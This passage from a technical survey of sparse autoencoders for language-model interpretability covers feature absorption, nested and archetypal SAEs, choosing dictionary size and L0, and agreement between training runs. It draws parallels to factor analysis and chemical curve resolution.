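The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest group contains only the "animal" latent, with its direction fixed at a. Without absorption, the latent reconstructs the dog as a, leaving a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the latent is inactive and the error is 2. In general the error is 1 + ε², which is lowest at ε = 0, so minimizing the nested loss gives the correct answer.

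This result depends on the angle between the true directions. If a and d have an inner product of c, the "animal" latent alone fits the dog best with an activation of 1 + c, and the second latent learns only the part of d perpendicular to a. The nested loss still narrows the range to one answer, but that answer is wrong unless c is zero.

The first direction may also drift. With equal numbers of cats and dogs and no offset, the best single direction leans 32 degrees from a toward d. This is an example of feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proposes an adjusted nested SAE to address this.

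In practice, nesting greatly reduces absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested groups on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. The nested SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the standard one spread the information over three. But the nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

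Some of the other evidence for nested SAEs has since weakened. They had performed especially well on two benchmarks that test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on both can fall as an SAE trains, and advised against using either. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

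Tests with known features are more informative. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features, about two-thirds of them in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. Nested SAEs were better than the four other types at detecting when features were active. Their best F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was about 0.88 out of 1. Supervised probes reached 0.97, so the data contained enough information to do better. The nested SAEs also reconstructed the data poorly, and when few latents were active per input, many were never active on any input.

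The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use nested training for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that separate training runs may still not learn the same features, even with nesting. *SAE++* (2026) also proves, for a simplified linear model, that errors grow because all the groups share the same early latents.

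### Other remedies

Other designs build in a hierarchy more explicitly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small SAE for general concepts with further SAEs for their refinements, only a few of which run on each input. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs that learn pairs of general and specific latents. The specific latent must be active only when the general one is, and the two must also be linked in the reconstruction. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs learn such pairs much better than earlier SAEs. *C²R* (2026) instead penalizes redundant activations, on the grounds that absorption depends on when latents are active rather than on the angles between their directions.

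A more flexible encoder is not enough by itself to recover the true features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. It explained more of the variance when they packed the features into fewer dimensions, which suggests that it used chance overlaps between directions.

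Peng and colleagues found that letting more latents be active at once may be enough to keep a general feature's latent accurate as SAEs grow. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. On average, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were the best at recovering both general and specific features in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. The latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the SAEs grew, then improved again in the largest ones. Those SAEs could also use 128 latents per text, compared with 32 in the smallest, and the drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 too.

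This fits the dog example, since saving an activation brings little benefit when there are activations to spare. However, Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. They studied activations for single tokens and SAEs with at most about 65,000 latents, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

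## Decompositions with the wrong number of components

The uniqueness theorems for NMF, simplexes and ICA all take the number of components as given. If it is too high by one, an exact NMF is never unique. We can add a second copy of any profile s and divide its amounts a between the two copies however we like:

as = a′s + a″s, with a′ + a″ = a.

If the number is too low, there is usually no exact solution, and the best approximation has to leave components out or combine them.

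### Singular values and random data

Chemists estimate the number of compounds by counting the large singular values of the data. Noise makes all the singular values positive, but Sawall and colleagues explain that the meaningful ones still stand out clearly if the noise is weak enough relative to the signal. The count can miss a compound whose signal is weaker than the noise. It also includes only independent components, so two compounds whose concentrations always keep the same ratio count as one.

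Psychologists choose the number of factors using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the tests' variance each factor accounts for. For the four tests in the verbal and mathematical example, the eigenvalues are 1.64, 1.64, 0.36 and 0.36, which suggests two factors. In 1960 Kaiser proposed keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. But the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so some exceed 1 by chance even if the tests have nothing in common.

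Horn's parallel analysis (1965) corrects for this. The analyst generates random data with the same number of people and tests, computes its eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors in the real data whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. For p unrelated tests and n people, the largest random eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))². With 50 tests and 200 people that is 2.25, so Kaiser's threshold of 1 would be far too low.

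In simulations by Ruscio and Roche (2012), parallel analysis found the right number of factors 76% of the time. A method that compares the data with simulated data sets of known structure reached 87%, and when the two methods agreed, they were right 92% of the time. None of these simulations had more than five factors.

Keeping too few components can merge separate abilities. If each verbal test also has a correlation of 0.1 with each mathematical test, the eigenvalues become 1.84, 1.44, 0.36 and 0.36. The first principal component then weights all four tests equally, so an analyst who keeps only that component sees what looks like general ability, although the two abilities are nearly unrelated. An analyst who keeps too many factors may split a real ability in two or name a trait after a chance pattern in one sample.

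### Too few latents

An SAE has two component counts, the dictionary size and L0. We cannot determine the right dictionary size from singular values, because a matrix of 768-entry activation vectors has at most 768 nonzero singular values, however many features the vectors contain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of "effective features" from SAE activations, but this number measures the capacity a network needs rather than how many concepts it represents. A network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones, because rare features count for less.

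In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tested what happens when the dictionary is too small. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features with perpendicular directions. The first was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second one was active:

| Second feature's frequency when the first is on / off | What the latent learns | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
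| 20% / 20% (independent) | The first feature | Not needed |
| 20% / 0% (only with the first) | The first plus about a quarter of the second | None |
| 20% / 10% (positively correlated) | The first plus some of the second | Can restore the first feature |
| 10% / 20% (negatively correlated) | The first minus some of the second | None |

The reconstruction error causes this mixing. In the second row, a latent that has no component along the second feature reconstructs none of it when it occurs. Tilting the latent slightly toward that feature recovers part of it and adds little error on the other inputs. The calculation that gave a tilt of 32 degrees for cats and dogs gives 13 degrees here, which makes the second feature's component 0.24 times as large as the first's, close to the quarter found in the experiment.

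A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case because the tilt doesn't change which inputs activate the latent. If the second feature also occurs alone, the tilt activates the latent on those inputs too, so a strong enough penalty can prevent the tilt. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. The strict hierarchy in the second row would instead lead to feature absorption.

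To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained one, continued training, and checked how far the old directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along 64 random directions, a correction similar to parallel analysis. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. In a separate test, they added a single latent, which learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel," an HTML attribute used in such links, lost the most of this direction.

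### Too few active latents

Even a large enough dictionary can mix features if L0 is too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026). They generated data from 50 features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were active on average. They trained SAEs with 50 latents on this data using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch. The SAE recovered every feature when L0 was set to 11. At 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures, and at 5, every latent was affected.

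The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

The proof considers inputs on which latent i is active with strength m_i, while feature j is present with strength m_j but its latent is not among the k largest. Tilting direction i toward feature j by a small amount ε changes the squared error by

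−2ε m_i m_j + terms of order ε².

On all other inputs, the change is at most of order ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder.

In further experiments, SAEs with a low L0 added to their latents positive components of positively correlated features and negative components of negatively correlated ones. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely occur together.

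Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to detect this from the dictionary alone. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more similar. The proposed measure is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of the h directions:

c = (2 / (h(h − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |cos(w_i, w_j)|.

In the simulated data, c was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Most public SAEs whose L0 could be looked up had an L0 below 100.

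The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but a curve for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed purer than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, so the same setting was probably too low for some latents and too high for others.

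The right L0 also depends on the dictionary size. An SAE with 25 latents can track only half of the 50 simulated features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active at once, and c was lowest near an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11. If in doubt, starting training with a high L0 seems safer. SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 never fully recovered.

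### Latents that split

Larger dictionaries reduce hedging, but they also divide features more finely. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a set of latents that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error added something new, while one that raised it mostly duplicated latents already in the smaller SAE. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to be new. By this threshold,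 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new, including one for the phrase "make sure," so the smallest SAE was incomplete, not just coarser.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose every input shows one of three colors and one of three shapes, all with perpendicular directions and strength 1. An SAE with six latents, one for each color and shape, represents a blue square with two activations. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, which lowers the L1 penalty just as absorption did in the dog example. The singular values would indicate five components rather than six or nine, because every input has exactly one color and one shape, and so the inputs span only five dimensions.

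Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people and German. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the latents.

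Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is canonical and recommend choosing one for the task. *Med-SegLens* (2026) did this for medical images. It compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the input and preferred the middle size, because the smallest dictionary had broad latents and the largest had fragmented latents and many that were never active.

There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that large ones inevitably combine concepts. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44. Combining concepts lets an SAE use fewer active features, so SAEs with a higher L0 might have combined fewer concepts. Peng and colleagues' results on general features also suggest this, but testing it would require varying dictionary size and L0 together.

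### Later evidence on L0

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that far fewer SAE directions recurred across training runs when L0 was high. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each L0 on Pythia-70m, a small language model. With 64 active latents, 64% of the directions recurred in all three runs, compared with 56% with 128 active latents and only 3% with 256.

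This doesn't contradict the value of 200 for larger models, but it does show that 200 isn't a universal target. For Pythia-70m, 256 active latents is half of the model's 512 dimensions, while 200 is less than a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. Recurrence alone isn't a sufficient criterion either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations much worse than TopK SAEs of comparable sparsity.

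In the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 34 features are active on average. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. At higher L0, the latents detected more of each feature's occurrences but gave more false alarms, and no setting produced near-perfect latents. Choosing L0 well therefore doesn't make up for a dictionary that is too small or for the other limits of SAE training.

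Methods that choose L0 automatically are not yet reliable. One approach activates latents until their combined length is close to the input's. In *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE of this type settled at an L0 of about 1,184, while the other SAEs had a target of 380. It explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 97.0% for TopK, but better reconstruction is not evidence of a better L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to minimize c during training. This worked well on simulated data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

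The best setting may also depend on what the latents are used for. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used them to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts. Sparser codes generally made the estimates more accurate, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often when the codes were less sparse.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

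Horn's comparison with random data is easier to adapt to SAEs than the count of singular values. Lim and colleagues used a version of it to check their matches between training runs. They rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair of directions then reached their threshold of 0.7, so the matches they had counted were not due to chance.

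Evaluations of SAEs need similar baselines. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score on those evaluations doesn't show that the dictionary has the right size or directions.

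A closer equivalent of parallel analysis would train SAEs of increasing size on both the activations and Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The Gaussian data contain no sparse features, so a larger dictionary can improve the fit there only by covering the space more finely. If doubling the dictionary improves the fit no more on the real activations than on the Gaussian data, the extra latents are not evidence of extra features. This test is a proposal rather than an established method, and it could still overcount concepts that occupy a curve, such as the days of the week.

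## Archetypal sparse autoencoders and agreement between training runs

Uniqueness became a practical concern for SAE researchers in January 2025, when Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose released a comparison of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their features, even though they were trained on the same data in the same order.

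Latents have no fixed order, so they must be paired up before two training runs can be compared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose applied it once to the decoder directions and once to the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Most pairs were either close matches or clearly unrelated.

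They also trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Two of these runs shared 42% of their features, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of about 0.1. A single training run therefore probably misses features a researcher would want to know about.

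Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

### A higher score on the same model

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure agreement between two dictionaries of n directions by

(1/n) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

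where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. This is the average similarity after the best pairing, and it equals 1 if the dictionaries differ only in order, scale and sign. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Since Paulo and Belrose found 42% on the same model, the size of the language model cannot explain the difference.

The two figures differ partly because 0.80 is an average and 42% is the share of latents that pass a threshold. If half the latents match at 0.95 and the other half at 0.65, the average is 0.80 but only half pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree, which Song and colleagues do not. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting an average, a count based on the decoder, and a stricter count that also requires the encoders to agree.

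But Song and colleagues' dictionaries also seem to agree more. Of the 16,383 matched pairs they list for one comparison, 83% had a decoder similarity above 0.58. Their SAEs had half as many latents and decomposed the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) instead of the output of a single layer. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest agreement. Careful tuning can therefore achieve this much agreement, but a researcher who downloads an SAE should probably expect less.

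Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between training runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Latents that are rarely or never active may explain some of this disagreement, since training does little to constrain their directions. For example, in the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with an L0 of 256, 69% of the latents were never active. Excluding these raises the share of recurring directions from 3% to about 16%, still far lower than in their sparser SAEs.

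### The congruence coefficient

Psychologists have long compared factors from different samples in the same way. Cyril Burt introduced their measure in 1948, and it is now called Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings x and y, it is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²),

which is the cosine similarity under another name. By a common convention, two factors are equal if φ is above 0.95 and fairly similar if it is between 0.85 and 0.94. These cut-offs come from practitioners of factor analysis, who judged how similar various factors were. Other cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95, and *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes them as mostly rules of thumb.

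SAE researchers who use a cut-off of 0.7 are more lenient than any of these conventions. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, 0.85 is 32 degrees, and 0.7 is almost 46 degrees. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept some of the errors from earlier sections. In the example with four mental tests, the verbal factor and the general factor have a congruence of 0.71, so the two competing rotations would count as partly the same answer. The true direction for "dog" and the direction that has fully absorbed "animal" also have a similarity of 0.71.

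A threshold of 0.7 can seem strict because of the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. With ten tests, and so ten dimensions, that is 0.32, and a random pair exceeds 0.7 in absolute value about once in 60 tries. An analyst who looks for the best match among several factors could easily mistake a chance match for a real one, so Korth and Tucker (1975) simulated how high the coefficient gets by chance in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, the typical magnitude is 0.04, and 0.7 practically never occurs by chance.

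However, two latents can match better than chance without being the same feature. Psychologists found that significance tests often accept a congruence below 0.80 for factors known to differ. The gap between a better-than-chance match and a match close enough to indicate the same feature grows with the number of dimensions, because the similarity expected by chance falls while a given angle still represents the same degree of difference. A similarity of 0.7 between two latents is overwhelming evidence that they are related, but weak evidence that they are the same feature.

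Researchers can also compare what the latents do. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of recurring latents with those of their best matches in other runs and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the written explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. So most matches seem to be better than the minimum of 0.7 suggests.

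### Directions built from data points

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make dictionaries more consistent by restricting where the directions can lie. In a strict archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The directions therefore stay inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every point.

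Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be too expensive. Fel and colleagues instead sort the vectors into 32,000 clusters with an algorithm called k-means and use the clusters' centers, or centroids. The dictionary, with one direction per row, is

D = WC + Λ.

The rows of C are the centroids, which stay fixed. Training adjusts the weights W and a correction Λ, which lets each direction move up to a distance δ from the weighted average.

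The idea resembles the pure-pixel methods of remote sensing, and it has the same weakness when there are no pure samples. In the chemists' two-channel example, every strict archetypal SAE that fits the data exactly would learn the same wrong spectra, those of the most extreme mixtures at 0.68 and 0.32.

Fel and colleagues compared archetypal and TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model. With 2,000 latents, the average matched similarity between runs was 0.93 for archetypal SAEs and 0.54 for TopK SAEs, and both explained about 89% of the variance. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each and tested whether single latents could detect the objects. Archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate, compared with 81% for TopK.

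### The shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the agreement between runs. At the start of training, W is the identity matrix and Λ is zero, so D equals C and each direction sits exactly on a centroid. All runs use the same centroids, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins and only have to stay close during training for the runs to agree.

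Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move toward each other. To test for stabilization, they trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between their dictionaries, defined as one minus the average similarity of each direction to its nearest counterpart. When two archetypal SAEs had the same starting point, the distance stayed near zero throughout training. With random starts, archetypal SAEs converged less than ordinary TopK SAEs, even though both archetypal runs used the same centroids. The archetypal distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while the TopK distance fell to 0.17.

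In another experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the k-means start. Distance here is one minus the average similarity after the best one-to-one pairing, and fit is the share of variance explained:

| SAE | Starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | Fit, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Fit, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
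| TopK | Centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAEs with the k-means start agreed more between runs than the archetypal ones did, and they fit the data better. In these tests, the shared start accounted for the agreement, and the archetypal constraint reduced it.

The constraint might not help, for a geometric reason. If we center the data by subtracting the mean, as Brzozowski and Chung did, the centroids weighted by cluster size average to zero, so the origin lies inside their convex hull. If the centroids also span the whole space, the hull contains a short vector in every direction. The constraint then rules out no direction, because an SAE can make up for a short vector with a larger activation. This follows from the definition rather than from an experiment. It also suggests that the archetypal SAEs fit worse because they are harder to train, whereas Brzozowski and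 Chung attribute the worse fit to the smaller set of allowed dictionaries.

Without centering, the constraint can rule out directions, but cosine similarity becomes misleading. Let μ be the mean, and let two centroids differ from it by vectors u and v of equal length. If μ, u and v are all perpendicular, the similarity of the centroids is

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖u‖²),

although u and v have nothing in common. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between centroids was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after it. According to the formula, a mean three-quarters as long as u is enough to produce the higher value. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized their data, which would remove this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

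Brzozowski and Chung's critique has limits. They used one layer of one language model and pictures of rabbits, and they didn't search for better training settings. They also didn't repeat the collage test, which measures how well features recover known objects rather than how well training runs agree. The archetypal constraint or the k-means start might help on that test. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

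Researchers who retrain an SAE may want the latents to keep their old labels, and starting from the same directions as before makes that more likely. But the resulting agreement is misleading when someone treats it as evidence about the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between neighboring layers.

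The order of the training data could have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes their runs easier to match, so agreement could be lower if the order changed as well.

### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

If two runs with the same data and objective produce dictionaries that differ in more than order and scale, either at least one run failed to find the best solution or several solutions are equally good. If one run has a higher final loss, it did not reach the optimum. If the losses are equal, both runs could be optimal, or both could be stuck in local minima with the same loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local minima, and add that TopK may make the problem worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces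 another, but equally good optimal solutions would lead to the same disagreement.

Even when training runs disagree, some of their latents may be correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 80 true features and SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs' average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. The first average covers only the 80 latents that best match a true feature, while the second covers all 160, so surplus latents can make an SAE look unreliable even if it has found nearly every feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that latents that don't recur individually may still lie in a subspace that does.

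Agreement is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. Every analyst who computes the first principal component of the same test scores gets the same answer, even though other rotations fit equally well. Chemists who start MCR-ALS from the same guess will also agree, however large the area of feasible solutions is. Using different starting points removes that cause, but runs can still agree because of a bias in the objective, such as the way the L1 penalty favors narrow angles and feature absorption.

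Agreement between runs with different starts shows that the data and the training method together largely determine a latent. To find out how much the method contributes, one would have to change it, for instance by comparing TopK SAEs with nested ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for real models, because no one can check whether the training data contain the codes it requires. They describe a high score as evidence of approximate consistency "rather than a formal identifiability guarantee."

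### Agreement and the amount of training data

More training data might seem like an obvious remedy. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, if four assumptions hold as the data grow:

- both runs have the same architecture and objective;
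- the average loss on each sample approaches the true average;
- training approaches the best solution for its sample;
- all the best solutions have the same directions, apart from order.

The last two assumptions rule out failed optimization and ambiguity. More data makes the sample average more accurate, but it doesn't by itself make training succeed or the best solution unique.

In their experiments, published in October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, these are the percentages of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature:

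| Training vectors | SAE with L1 penalty | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. It was slightly worse than the reference with 5 million vectors and very close to it with 25 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while sharing few of its features, so a researcher who plans to study individual latents should not stop training as soon as reconstruction looks good.

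These percentages compare each SAE with a reference trained on at least ten times as much data, so they don't measure agreement between two equally well-trained SAEs. The runs may not have been independent either. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. For example, latent 2782 in one matches latent 2782 in the other. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had different random starts, so they probably shared one.

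A shared start would also explain why, with 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although the average similarity of the paired directions was only 0.45. Of the two latents numbered 2782 from the SAEs with an L1 penalty, one responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. They may be partners mainly because they started in the same place.

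## Components that can be identified when others cannot

An average similarity between two dictionaries doesn't show which latents to trust. Chemists have a similar problem when the area of feasible solutions is a single point for one compound and a wide island for another. Gillis and Rajkó list the terms they use:

- full uniqueness, if the data fix the spectrum and the concentrations of every compound;
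- partial uniqueness, if the data fix both for at least one compound but not for all;
- fractional uniqueness, if the data fix only the spectrum or only the concentrations of a compound;
- non-uniqueness, if the data fix nothing.

Researchers who work on NMF have mostly studied full uniqueness and call everything else non-unique, even if only one profile is in doubt.

### Zeros that fix a single spectrum

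Chemists proposed a theorem about single profiles in *Definition and detection of data-based uniqueness in evaluating bilinear (two-way) chemical measurements* (2015). Their test used Borgen plots, which limited it to three compounds. Gillis and Rajkó proved a version that starts from any one valid answer and works for any number of compounds. Suppose that r compounds have linearly independent spectra and concentrations, that the fit is exact, and that nothing is negative. The spectrum of one compound is then unique if

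- at least one sample contains only that compound;
- on the channels where it doesn't absorb, the spectra of the other r − 1 compounds are linearly independent.

The same holds for a compound's concentrations if we exchange samples and channels.

One of their examples, with rows and columns swapped to match X = AS, has three samples. Each contains a single compound, so the measured spectra are also the pure ones:

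| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compound 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compound 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Compound 1 doesn't absorb on channels 4 and 5. On those channels, the other two spectra are (2, 1) and (2, 2), which are linearly independent, so the spectrum of compound 1 is unique.

To see why, suppose that another valid answer builds sample 1 from two different spectra. Neither can absorb on channels 4 and 5, because nothing could cancel the absorption. That leaves only one spectrum to explain samples 2 and 3 on those channels. It would have to be proportional to both (2, 1) and (2, 2), which is impossible.

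The other two spectra are not unique. We can subtract spectrum 1 from spectrum 2, which leaves (0, 2, 0, 2, 1), and say that sample 2 also contains one unit of compound 1. This changes the concentrations of compound 1 but not its spectrum, so compound 1 has fractional uniqueness.

Without channel 5, even spectrum 1 is no longer unique. The spectra (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) also fit the data exactly. Sample 1 is the sum of the first two, sample 2 is twice the first plus the third, and sample 3 is twice the second plus the third. An earlier form of the theorem required only one channel on which compound 1 is absent and all the others absorb. Gillis and Rajkó used this example to show that the earlier condition guarantees only local uniqueness, meaning that every *nearby* answer contains spectrum 1. If we started Laursen and Hobolth's sampling algorithm from the three pure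 spectra, it would never change spectrum 1 and would wrongly give a range of zero for it.

Geometrically, the spectrum is at a corner of the inner polygon because of the pure sample, and at a corner of the outer polygon because of its zeros. Every valid triangle contains the inner polygon, so it contains this point. The triangle also lies inside the outer polygon, and a corner of that polygon is not between any two of its other points, so the point must be a corner of the triangle too.

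A single zero in the data is enough to make the polygons touch. Sawall, Kubis and colleagues show in *Multivariate curve resolution methods and the design of experiments* that if they touch along an edge of the outer polygon instead of at a corner, two line segments of valid spectra typically remain. But other samples can fix the spectrum. In another example by Gillis and Rajkó, the outer polygon is a square, with one sample in the middle of the bottom edge and two on the top edge. The triangle needs two corners on the top edge to enclose the two samples there. This leaves one corner for the bottom edge, which must coincide with the sample there.

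### One fixed spectrum can help to fix the next

In a larger example from the same paper, the theorem fixes the spectra one after another. Again, each sample contains one compound:

| | Spectrum on channels 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Compound 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Compound 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Compound 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| Compound 4 | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 |

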